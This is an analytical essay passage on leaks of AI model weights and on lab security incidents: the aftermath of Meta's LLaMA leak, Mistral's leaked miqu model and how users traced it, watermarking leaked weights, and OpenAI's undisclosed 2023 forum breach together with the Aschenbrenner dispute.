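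The leak probably did not cause Meta to build Llama 2. Meta trained the model between January and July 2023, according to its documentation, so the work had started before Meta announced the first LLaMA. Meta also had other reasons for openness. Zuckerberg said that year that he wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect much revenue from LLaMA in the near term. Habibi argues that a company in this position can gain more from outsiders' improvements than it would earn by selling access.

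The leak may have led Meta to loosen the licence or bring it forward, but there is no public evidence that it changed the decision. By June, Meta had seen that its restrictions kept out mainly the people who respected them, and that outsiders had made its model run on laptops at no cost to Meta. Someone at the company probably drew conclusions from that. But in the week of the leak, Meta was saying that it would continue with open research.

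The case that the leak led to the White House commitment is weaker. The published text doesn't mention LLaMA, and the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which excluded LLaMA. The commitment also called for insider-threat programmes, which are aimed at a company's own staff, while the LLaMA leaker seems to have been an outside recipient whom Meta had approved. The drafters surely knew about the leak, but the threat from rivals and foreign intelligence services was reason enough to ask companies to guard their weights.

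### What the leak itself changed

Posting the files on 4chan made the weights public and revealed that Meta had lost control of them. Public access to the weights led to the home experiments with llama.cpp and to any misuse, as it would have after a deliberate open release. The senators' letter and the press debate about openness happened because people knew Meta had lost control. If a single thief had copied LLaMA in secret, there would have been no letter and no crowd of hobbyists, and the only effects would have come from what the thief did with it.

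If Meta would have released Llama 2 in July even without the leak, the leak gave people without approval a head start of about four and a half months. They did a lot in that time, but the progress after July would probably have happened anyway. By August, the Vicuna team had rebuilt its chatbot on Llama 2, according to its release notes on GitHub. Willison had predicted in March that LLaMA would end up mainly as proof that such models could run at home, unless Meta relaxed the licence.

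People who welcomed the leak can cite it as proof that Meta's kind of restricted release doesn't work, but not as evidence against access through a company's own servers. *Runaway LLaMA* makes a stronger argument against restricted release. After the leak, bad actors could use the model freely while conscientious researchers kept to the rules, as Stanford did when it held back Alpaca's weights. An open release would have given both groups the same access.

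The opposing view, that Meta permanently lost control over a capable model, is plainly true. The loss came to matter less as better models became freely available, and a scammer today would have little reason to choose a model from early 2023. But Clark's worry still stands, because Meta could not have withdrawn or patched the copies if somebody had discovered a truly dangerous ability in LLaMA that spring. No such discovery became known, which is reassuring about LLaMA, but one case is little evidence of what would happen with a much more capable model.

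### Meta's release policy in 2026

Meta's policy has changed direction twice in 2026. In April it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised open models later. On 10 August Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under a permissive licence. In an essay that day, Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI under the control of a few companies or governments (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026).

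The essay also defends distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers trained Alpaca and Vicuna this way in 2023, using outputs from OpenAI's models. Stanford banned commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models.

Meta then released an open-weight version of Muse Spark, with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. At one byte per parameter, the file is 816 gigabytes, about six times the size of the largest LLaMA at 16 bits. It still fits on two expensive desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, and llama.cpp is one of the programs that can run it.

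Meta now has a formal procedure for the decision that the senators asked about in 2023. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says the open version received extra safety training and met release criteria from its own framework for advanced models. One reason for caution is that Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged that the earlier, closed version had probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological capabilities before safeguards were applied. Extra training may make a model's refusals harder to remove, but anyone with the weights can try as often as they like.

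Meta's incentives explain this well enough, and none of it looks like a lesson from the leak. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for theirs. In these releases, Meta does not appear to have repeated what it tried with LLaMA, which was to give full copies to selected researchers. Meta also keeps some of its best work closed. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reports that Meta announced a newer closed model only days before it opened Muse Spark. Meta has as much to lose from a leak of that model's weights as its competitors have from a leak of theirs.

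## The leaked Mistral model of January 2024

Mistral AI, a start-up in Paris, became known for giving models away. In December 2023 it released Mixtral, its best open model, as a torrent, and published an explanation three days later. It kept a better model, Mistral Medium, for paying customers. Willison notes in *Mixtral of experts* that people could use Mistral Medium only through Mistral's servers and that the company claimed it was competitive with GPT-4.

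On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day, according to VentureBeat. In the model's description, *miqu 70b*, miqudev did not identify its maker or training data. Miqudev announced the "first model in the potential series", gave Mistral's prompt format, and warned users not to change a setting that affects how the model handles long texts.

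### How users worked out where it came from

Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether the model's name, "miqu", stood for "Mistral quantized". The name was only weak evidence of the model's origin, because someone who wanted attention for an ordinary model could also have chosen it.

The prompt format was only slightly better evidence. It consists of the markers that a chat model expects around a user's question, and whoever does the final training chooses them, so anyone retraining a model could have adopted Mistral's format. The format did narrow the list of likely sources a little, as one user suggested in a Hugging Face thread titled *Model* by asking who else used it and had recently released a model.

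The wording of miqu's answers was stronger evidence. Dataconomy (2024) reproduces a post of 30 January reporting that miqu phrased its answers identically to Mistral Medium, even in Russian. Models with separate origins can be equally good but rarely produce the same wording, so a connection with Mistral was very likely. This did not prove a leak, because a model trained on Mistral Medium's answers would also pick up its phrasing, much as Alpaca picked up the style of OpenAI's model. One user in the *Model* thread proposed this explanation, and another thought miqu was a "frankenmerge", a model assembled from layers of existing ones.

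Benchmark scores drew the most attention, but they were the weakest of these clues because a model's quality doesn't show who made it. A post in TechBriefly (2024) reported that miqu scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, which was higher than Mistral Medium. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, miqu came just behind Mistral Medium, according to a post reproduced by Second State, a software company. The scores did make it less likely that a hobbyist had quickly put the model together.

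Nexesenex (2024), in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, tested an unusual setting in the miqu file. Models of this type represent a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers, and a base value determines how slowly the slowest pairs turn. Llama 2 models normally use a base of 10,000, but miqu's was 1,000,000. Nexesenex ran miqu with both values and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 4.65 with the higher base and 5.34 with the lower one, so somebody had trained the model with the higher base.

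Miqu could also handle about 32,000 tokens of text, eight times as many as Llama 2. Mixtral's file name listed the same length. Others had already extended Llama 2 to that length, but Nexesenex found that their version performed much worse. Meta's new CodeLlama 70B was listed with the same base value as miqu, but it scored 76.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, while miqu scored 86.5% at the same level of compression. These comparisons ruled out CodeLlama and the simplest kinds of Llama 2 retraining, but not a well-funded imitator.

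Miqudev posted only quantised files, a clue that seems to have received too little attention. Someone who had trained the model would also have had the full-precision weights and could have posted them. Their absence is consistent with miqudev having received a compressed copy from somebody else.

By 30 January, users had a strong case that miqu came from Mistral or from somebody closely imitating it, but they could not tell which, or who had posted the model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that some suspected Mistral itself had posted it, given the company's habit of releasing models by torrent.

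### What Mensch confirmed

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training had ended on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B.

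That was in late September 2023, so the "old" model was about four months old. It only slightly predated Mistral Medium's public launch, and its scores were close to those of a product Mistral was still selling.

Mensch did not say that miqu was Mistral Medium, but Smol AI, a newsletter that summarises discussions among AI developers, announced that he had confirmed it as an early version of that model. The similar wording makes a close relationship between the models likely. They could share training data, or one could be an earlier stage of the other. Mensch's statement is compatible with both possibilities.

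This was a leak, assuming that the employee was allowed to use the customer's copy, and Mistral's disclosure was forced. If Mistral learned of the leak from the upload, it disclosed it within about three days. It attributed the leak to a customer's employee, whereas Meta never publicly confirmed that the LLaMA files were genuine.

### The size of the files

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. At exactly 5 bits it would take up

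$$70 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{5}{8} \text{ bytes} = 43.75 \text{ GB}$$

The file list published by miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, shows that the real files were larger than this rule predicts:

| Version | Size by the simple rule | Actual size | Actual bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 17.5 GB | 25.5 GB | 2.9 |
| 4-bit | 35 GB | 41.4 GB | 4.7 |
| 5-bit | 43.8 GB | 48.8 GB | 5.6 |
| 16-bit | 140 GB | Not posted | – |

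As with llama.cpp's LLaMA files, part of the extra space holds scaling factors. The format also stores some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, so the "5-bit" label is approximate. Even so, the largest file was about a third the size of the original and would fit on a cheap 64-gigabyte memory stick. An employee with permission to use the file could easily have left with a copy.

### What a watermark can prove

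A watermark in a weight file is a hidden pattern that the developer can recognise later. The watermark Stanford used for Alpaca's demo instead marked the text the model wrote. Mensch did not say which kind Mistral had used or how it worked.

Suppose a developer adds a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ to some weights and subtracts it from others, following a secret pattern that is different for each customer. To test a leaked file, the developer subtracts the original weights and checks how well the remaining differences match each customer's pattern. With the wrong pattern, the matches and mismatches roughly cancel out. With the right one, they add up. If quantisation introduces random errors of typical size $\sigma$, then a pattern spread over $n$ weights stands out from the noise by

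$$z = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations. Even if the mark is only a hundredth of the size of the rounding error, a million marked weights give $z = 10$, which chance would practically never produce. A million is also a tiny part of 70 billion. Most of the marked weights round to the same value as before, but a few tip over to the next one, and over a million weights those few are enough.

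One visitor to miqu's page asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another user replied that Mistral itself had distributed the quantised version, which fits Mensch's description. Quantisation alone would not remove a watermark of this design. Someone trying to erase it would have a better chance by, for instance, training the model further or comparing two customers' copies to see where they differ.

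A watermark shared by every customer shows only that the file came from Mistral, while one unique to each customer also shows whose copy leaked. But it doesn't show how, since an employee could have posted the file or an intruder could have stolen it from the customer's server. Mensch therefore could not have learned from the watermark alone that the leaker was an employee, let alone an over-enthusiastic one, unless Mistral had marked a separate copy for each person. He must have had other information or made an assumption.

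Mistral does not appear to have said publicly that it found the leaker through the watermark. Mensch mentioned the watermark and the employee in the same sentence, which suggests a link, and three days would be enough time to test for it. But the employee could have confessed, or Mistral could have given this version to only one customer. Neither the employee nor the customer has been publicly named.

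The developer must also convince other people. It holds both the original weights and the secret patterns, so a sceptical court might ask whether it invented a matching pattern after the leak. A developer can guard against this by depositing the patterns with a third party before it sends out any copies. Mistral accused nobody by name, so the question of whether it had done this never came up.

### A request for credit

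Mensch also proposed an edit, titled *Might consider attribution*, to the description on the leaker's Hugging Face page. He did not ask for the files to be removed. The page's history shows that the edit was applied, and the files were still online about a year later.

Most people who replied were delighted. One called it the funniest pull request of all time. Several asked Mensch to release the original 16-bit weights now that the model was out anyway. One user objected at length that this was a stolen early-access model and that a game studio would have filed takedown notices and possibly sued. The user added that Mistral had let the model stay and people were still demanding more. Most of the replies to this user were mocking.

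The only visible removal request came from a user in a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*. The user argued that Hugging Face should remove the model unless miqudev explained where it came from, because tolerating leaks would discourage companies from sharing their work. One person promised in reply to upload the files again, and another planned to put them on a torrent. These were only comments, but they were credible because people had kept LLaMA in circulation despite Meta's takedown notices less than a year earlier.

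Mistral had little to gain from a removal request. At most, it would have kept some casual users away, and it would have risked a quarrel with the developers who had made the company popular. It would also have relied on the uncertain claim that copyright protects weights, and Mistral had started from Meta's weights. By asking for credit, Mistral publicly asserted its ownership without having to enforce it.

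The approach weakened any trade secret claim Mistral might have brought, though. A defendant's lawyer could have quoted "distributed quite openly" and pointed out that Mistral had left the files online with only a friendly comment. Mistral had probably decided by then not to sue.

### What people made from the leaked files

A quantised file is good for running a model but awkward for changing it, because most training software expects 16-bit weights. In *miqu-1-70b-sf*, 152334H therefore converted the 5-bit version back to 16 bits. This does not restore the lost precision. If quantisation rounded a weight from 0.137 to 0.14, the converted file stores 0.140. A user in the *Model* thread compared the conversion to scanning a blurry photograph so that it can be edited in Photoshop. The converted model still scored 74% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

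Other people, including Nexesenex, made smaller versions. One of Nexesenex's used under 2 bits per weight and could run on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It scored about 81% on HellaSwag, compared with 88% for a 3-bit version, a noticeable loss that still left the model usable.

Developers began training the leaked model further almost immediately. Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates an experimental version by two developers, Undi and IkariDev, to 31 January, the day of Mensch's post. IkariDev was also among those pressing Mensch for the original weights. Another retrained version, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, according to its maker. That is higher than miqu's 83.5, but Smol AI also quotes 84.5 for miqu, so the gain may be only noise.

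Merging needs no training. The recipe for *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacks miqu's layers 0 to 40, 20 to 60 and 40 to 80, so half of the original 80 layers appear twice. The result has 120 layers and about 103 billion parameters, all copied from miqu. Other merges combined miqu with different models. One of the better-known ones is *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0*, which Featherless AI's listing describes as an uncensored model for role-play and storytelling. The service still listed it in May 2026.

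By April 2025, Hugging Face counted 25 retrained models and 50 merges descended from 152334H's conversion. Many people never publish their versions, so these figures are a lower bound, but some of the models counted probably had hardly any users.

Mistral had attached no licence to the leaked model, so people wrote their own. 152334H permitted almost everything, including selling copies, but banned merging without permission. The 50 merges suggest that few people took the ban seriously, though some may have had permission. MiquMaid carried a noncommercial licence. The maker of Senku put only their own changes in the public domain. *miquliz 120b GGUF* warned that it used a leaked asset without a licence, and for the same reason Featherless AI's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 Safetensorsfix* describes its model as suitable only for personal use. None of these people could grant Mistral's rights in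 the model, if it had any.

Mensch's request for credit fared better. The pages for the 103-billion-parameter merge and for miquliz both name Mistral as the original model's maker, and the first also urges readers to use the company's "newer, better, official models". It is hard to tell how much his request contributed, because hobbyists who merge models usually list the source models anyway.

### Did the leak hurt Mistral?

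There is no visible sign that the leak harmed Mistral commercially. On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after Mensch's post, Mistral launched Mistral Large, its new top model, and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would offer the model through its Azure cloud service. Such deals take time to negotiate, so the talks had probably begun before the leak. The partnership is evidence that the leak did not deter Microsoft, but it is not evidence that the leak helped bring about the deal.

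Mistral probably lost some sales. One user in the attribution thread reported running miqu on a rented server for $30 a month, with answers to short queries in under a minute, and said that nothing comparable was cheaper. Mistral had no realistic chance of selling much to hobbyists like this, and a company with lawyers would hesitate to build a product on a leaked, unlicensed file. Mistral has published no figures that would show how much it lost. It may also have lost something less visible, such as a customer's trust or its own willingness to hand out weights early.

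The quick confirmation had clear benefits. It ended the theory that Mistral had staged the leak, and the debate about whether the model was a merge or an imitation. Calling the model old also turned an embarrassing leak into good publicity, because readers concluded that Mistral's current models must be much better. VentureBeat took Mensch's closing "stay tuned!" as a hint that Mistral might soon match or exceed GPT-4, and The Decoder expected a model on par with it. These expectations were too optimistic, since Mistral itself ranked Mistral Large second to GPT-4 when the model came out.

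Mensch's statement got a friendly reception, but he did not say how many customers had copies, whether they kept them, or whether Mistral had changed anything to prevent another leak. Few people asked, perhaps because the joke on Hugging Face had made such questions seem humourless.

### Would it have worked for a newer or more dangerous model?

Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model posed little danger and a stronger one was nearly ready. The leaked model was old, but it came close to Mistral's best product on sale and did better in some early tests. If the leaked file had been Mistral Large in the week before its launch, the company could not have called it outdated, and Microsoft might have questioned Mistral about the leak.

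The part about danger is more convincing. Miqu was weaker than GPT-4 and only somewhat better than Mixtral, which Mistral had published on purpose. No serious misuse of Miqu is on record. Makers of derivatives soon offered uncensored versions, but mostly for fiction and role-play. If the model could have substantially helped someone build a weapon, responding with a joke and a request for credit would have been irresponsible, and a removal request would have been worth making even if it only slowed people down.

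The low stakes only partly explain Mistral's response. LLaMA was also fairly harmless, yet Meta responded with evasive statements and takedown notices. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was a much larger target for politicians and had no precedent to learn from. Still, Mistral at least avoided the trouble Meta had from fighting over files it could not recover.

Mensch could also have answered as quickly if the model had been dangerous. Confirming within days that a leaked file is genuine matters more for a dangerous model, because other companies and governments need to know what is in circulation. They would also need the details that Mensch left out, above all what the model can do and who else has a copy.

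## The OpenAI forum breach of 2023 and fifteen months of silence

In early 2023, someone broke into an internal forum where employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discussed their work. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed, so OpenAI could choose whom to tell, unlike Meta and Mistral, which had to respond to files that strangers were already downloading. OpenAI told its employees and its board. The public found out from The New York Times on 4 July 2024.

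### What the Times reported and what OpenAI confirmed

The Times article, reprinted in full by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the breach. They said the intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

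The article mentions that the Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time, but OpenAI confirmed the core of the story. In an email quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, a spokesperson said that the company told its board and employees in 2023 and that it "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The spokesperson did not say what the issue was, how long the intruder had access or which discussions the intruder read.

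According to a November 2026 Reuters report, in the version NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, the stolen details were about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI replied that the hacker had accessed only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. This does not show how sensitive the channels were. The report also says OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

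| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| A breach happened, and OpenAI told its board and staff in 2023 | OpenAI, on the record |
| OpenAI fixed the cause | OpenAI, on the record |
| The intruder did not reach the models | Two unnamed people |
| The stolen details were about GPT-4 | Reuters, in 2026 |
| The intruder read only company-wide channels | OpenAI, in 2026 |
| OpenAI did not tell the FBI | Two unnamed people |
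| The intruder was a private individual | OpenAI's executives, according to two unnamed people |

The fifteen months of silence run from the staff meeting to the article. The delay between discovery and public disclosure is uncertain, because OpenAI has never said when it discovered the breach. The delay was about eighteen months if OpenAI noticed the intruder in January 2023, and a little over fourteen if it noticed in late April. Without the discovery date, nobody can judge whether OpenAI's leaders took "swift action" in telling the staff, as a commentary from United Nations University says they did.

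### Did it matter that no customer data was taken?

Executives kept the breach private, the two people said, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The breach-notification laws of 2023 largely reflected the same sensible idea, that people should be told when their personal data leaks because they can then change a password or watch for fraud. A ChatGPT user could have done nothing useful after learning that a stranger had read about the design of GPT-4.

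OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet is a weak measure of what was at stake, though. Its technical report on GPT-4, published on 14 March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training method and data, citing competition and safety. The company evidently thought such details were valuable and must have worried about who might use them. It could still reasonably have kept quiet about losing some of them if the intruder got only trivial ones or if publicity would have made the loss worse. But OpenAI has not published anything that would let an outsider check whether the intruder got only trivial details.

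Even a modest shortcut from the stolen notes would have been valuable to a competitor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. If the notes had saved a rival a tenth of that in failed experiments, a hypothetical share, they would have been worth more than $10 million.

The argument that the theft did not harm the public is stronger. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do much harm to society if someone else had it. She thought it might speed up a bad actor later but called this speculative. Notes about GPT-4, an older model, were presumably even less dangerous. Some OpenAI employees, however, feared that China could steal technology that was mostly a tool for work and research in 2023 but might eventually threaten national security.

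The case is less clear for partners than for customers. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building products on GPT-4, so it had an interest in keeping the design secret even if the intruder took none of Microsoft's data. The reports don't mention whether OpenAI told Microsoft.

These considerations concern public disclosure. A report to the FBI would not have informed competitors, so OpenAI needed a separate reason not to make one.

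### How sure could OpenAI be about the intruder?

OpenAI's stated reason was that the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and that the breach therefore did not threaten national security. The two people described this as the executives' belief, and OpenAI has not published the evidence for it.

A company that investigates a breach alone can usually see which account the intruder used, when they connected, what they read and from which network address. That address may belong to a rented server or to a hacked computer whose owner knows nothing about it. Police with a court order can require the hosting company to say who paid for the server, then follow the payment. Intelligence agencies can compare the traces with those from other intrusions. A private security firm that has worked for other victims can do some of this comparison too, but it can't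 compel anyone to hand over records. Whether OpenAI hired such a firm is not public.

"No known ties" is therefore only as informative as the search for them. Suppose that, before looking, a company gives a 20% chance that the intruder works for a state. Suppose also that its own investigation would miss the connection in 70% of such cases, because state hackers try to hide it, and that it never wrongly finds one. If it then finds no ties, the chance that the intruder works for a state is

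$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 15\%$$

The search barely changed the probability, but other evidence could change it much more. If the intruder had written to OpenAI to boast or demand money, which a private individual might do half the time and a state hacker perhaps one time in twenty, the 20% chance of a state hacker would fall to about 2%. All these numbers are invented, but they show why the executives' confidence could have been well founded or almost baseless, depending on what evidence they had.

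OpenAI didn't call the FBI because it thought no foreign government was involved, even though the FBI was well placed to check whether that was true. A private individual could also sell stolen notes to a government later, and the company would probably never know.

Even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, that is not entirely reassuring. GZERO Media summarised the staff's worry that if one private individual could get in, a foreign adversary could as well. Break-ins by amateurs are stronger evidence of weak security than those by an intelligence service, which can defeat good defences.

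### How OpenAI handled incidents with user data

A few weeks before the staff meeting, OpenAI had a very different incident. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published a detailed account of the cause on 24 March.

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a fast temporary store and shared a pool of connections to it. Each connection matched replies to requests by their order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before the reply arrived, the reply stayed in the connection and could go to whoever used it next. Usually this produced an error, but if the leftover data was of the right type, the next user saw it. Early that morning, OpenAI made a change that caused many more cancellations than usual, which exposed the bug.

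While investigating, OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, the last four digits of card numbers and expiry dates. Users were posting screenshots of the exposed chat titles, so OpenAI could not have hidden that leak. But nobody outside the company seems to have known about the payment details before OpenAI announced them, so disclosing them was voluntary.

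In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse visits to the website for its API (the service through which developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models). Mixpanel detected the intrusion by 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day. It said the attacker might have obtained information including names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but not data such as chats, passwords and payment details. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel. It did not say how many people were affected.

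| Incident | OpenAI knew | The public knew | Detail from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug | 20 March 2023 | 20 March (chat titles), 24 March (payment data) | Cause, time window, share of subscribers, types of data |
| Forum breach | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | Confirmation and a few sentences |
| Mixpanel breach | November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | Dates, types of data, what the attacker did not get |

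The comparison makes OpenAI's handling of user data look somewhat better than it was, because companies in Europe and many US states have legal duties when personal data leaks, and the weakness in the Mixpanel case was in another company's system. Still, the account of the ChatGPT bug went well beyond a minimal notice, and it shows that OpenAI could investigate an incident and write it up in four days when it wanted to.

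### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, thought the company's security was too weak and took the matter to the board. He was on the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to Reuters. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights and important research secrets.

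In a June 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he first showed the memo to some colleagues and a couple of senior people, most of whom found it helpful. A "major security incident" a few weeks later led him to send it to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed the leadership about security. The company's personnel department then gave him a formal warning. He said someone there called worrying about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. The commentator Zvi called both objections absurd in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner conceded that he could have been more diplomatic.

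The memo's concern was difficult to address. The Times pointed out that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, and Matt Knight, then its head of security, said the company needed the best people it could get. A company can still limit what each employee can read, whatever their nationality, which would also reduce what an intruder could read with a stolen account.

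### Which incident did he mean?

The Times took the incident in the interview to be the forum breach, but the dates don't fit. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. His own account supports that timing. He said OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares become theirs, normally after a year. He was dismissed in the spring of 2024, so he must have joined around the spring of 2023 or later. OpenAI had already explained the breach to its staff that April, so he could hardly have written a memo as an employee several weeks before it.

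Aschenbrenner may have been talking about another incident, later in 2023, that OpenAI has never described in public. Or he may have heard about the forum breach only after writing the memo and told the story as if the breach had happened then. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at this point was not the incident he meant, but the footnote doesn't identify the item. Reuters reports that he gave the memo to board members later in 2023, after the hack, which fits either explanation.

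The possibility of a second incident has received too little attention. If there was one, OpenAI has kept it quiet for about three years, and the public knows only that Aschenbrenner, a former employee, called it major. If there wasn't, the board had already heard about the breach before his memo. The Star's copy of the Times article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), leaves out both that executives informed the board and the part of Bourgeois's reply about the dates. Its readers could easily have concluded that the board learned of the breach from Aschenbrenner.

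### His dismissal

The Information first reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher for alleged leaking, but could not determine what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner told Patel that his alleged leak was a document of ideas about the safety and security measures needed on the way to more advanced AI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He considered this already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team.

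He also said the company told him that the earlier warning about the memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. Before the dismissal, a lawyer had asked him about his views on AI and government, and whether his team was loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter supporting Altman when the board tried to remove him in November 2023.

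Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could regard the shared document as the cause of his dismissal and the earlier memo as part of his record, and Aschenbrenner could still be right that he would have kept his job without the memo. Deciding between the accounts would require the dismissal documents, which neither side has published. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised his claims in June.

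Aschenbrenner had reasons to present himself as someone punished for being right. He published a long essay on the future of AI around the time of the interview and, as Fortune (2025) reports, later based a hedge fund's investment strategy on it. But he also said he had turned down nearly $1 million in shares because he would have had to sign an agreement restricting what he could say. His account is specific enough that OpenAI could have corrected it. The company's published reply to the Times disputed his conclusions and the handling of one incident, but not the warning itself.

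### What the silence achieved

Nobody has reported a copycat attack on OpenAI from the months after April 2023, but that doesn't show that silence prevented one. OpenAI said it had fixed the cause of the breach. If so, copycats could not have exploited the same weakness even if the breach had been public.

OpenAI probably avoided some trouble with regulators by staying silent. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the ChatGPT bug among other reasons, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. In July, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for records about the same bug. No inquiry into the forum breach is known from that period, as one would expect if no regulator had heard of it. The staff meeting took place during or just after the dispute with Italy, which would have been an awkward time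 to announce another security failure, though no source says that this influenced the decision to stay silent.

The silence made it harder for people outside OpenAI to judge its security. Altman testified to the Senate about the risks of AI in May 2023, and in July OpenAI made the same security commitments to the White House as Meta. Unless somebody told them privately, the senators and officials did not know that an outsider had recently been reading the company's internal discussions. Other developers might have had the same weakness, but they could not check because OpenAI never said what it was.

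As with LLaMA's many recipients, the number of people who knew made a leak likely. If 400 people heard about the breach and each had only a 1 in 6,000 chance per month of telling a journalist, the probability that none of them would talk in fifteen months is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{6000}\right)^{400 \times 15} \approx 37\%$$

The two people who spoke to the Times were presumably current or former employees, though the article says only that they were familiar with the incident. If OpenAI had disclosed the breach first, it could have told the public, before anyone asked, that the intruder had not reached its models or its customers' data. Instead, most people learned about the breach at the same time as they learned that OpenAI had not told the FBI and had dismissed an employee who worried about spies. By then, the delay seems to have gained the company little except that the story appeared after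 the dispute with Italy was over.

Telling the employees was still right, even though it made a leak more likely, because they wrote in the forum and needed to know that an outsider had read it. An executive who wanted to keep the breach secret for good would have told as few people as possible, so the all-hands meeting is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders considered the breach minor, as the two people said.

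### Congress and the press in 2024

Some coverage focused mainly on the silence, including Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. Fortune (2024) reported the breach together with a flaw in a ChatGPT desktop app, which had stored conversations unencrypted until OpenAI patched it.

On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman. Among other things, they asked how OpenAI identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). NM Political Report quotes the senators as saying that the public must be able to trust the company's "cybersecurity policies" as well as its safety testing and its promises. They gave Altman until 13 August to answer.

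The U.S. Senate letter cites the Times article on the breach in a footnote. But The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* describes the letter as a response to a series of reports, including some about safety researchers leaving and employees' complaints about safety. The breach alone might not have been enough to prompt the letter.

In a separate letter about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, Senator Charles Grassley asked for records of every employee request for permission to give information to federal authorities, and asked whether the company had granted it. This is relevant to the forum breach because hundreds of employees knew about the breach for more than a year, and the Times found no sign that the FBI knew.

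In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed an attempted attack on its staff. Fortune (2024) reports that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, posed as a ChatGPT user and sent employees emails with malicious attachments. OpenAI said its existing controls stopped the emails from reaching their work accounts. This time the company volunteered the information and named a suspected country, though the attack had failed and so was much easier to announce.

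### What came out in 2026

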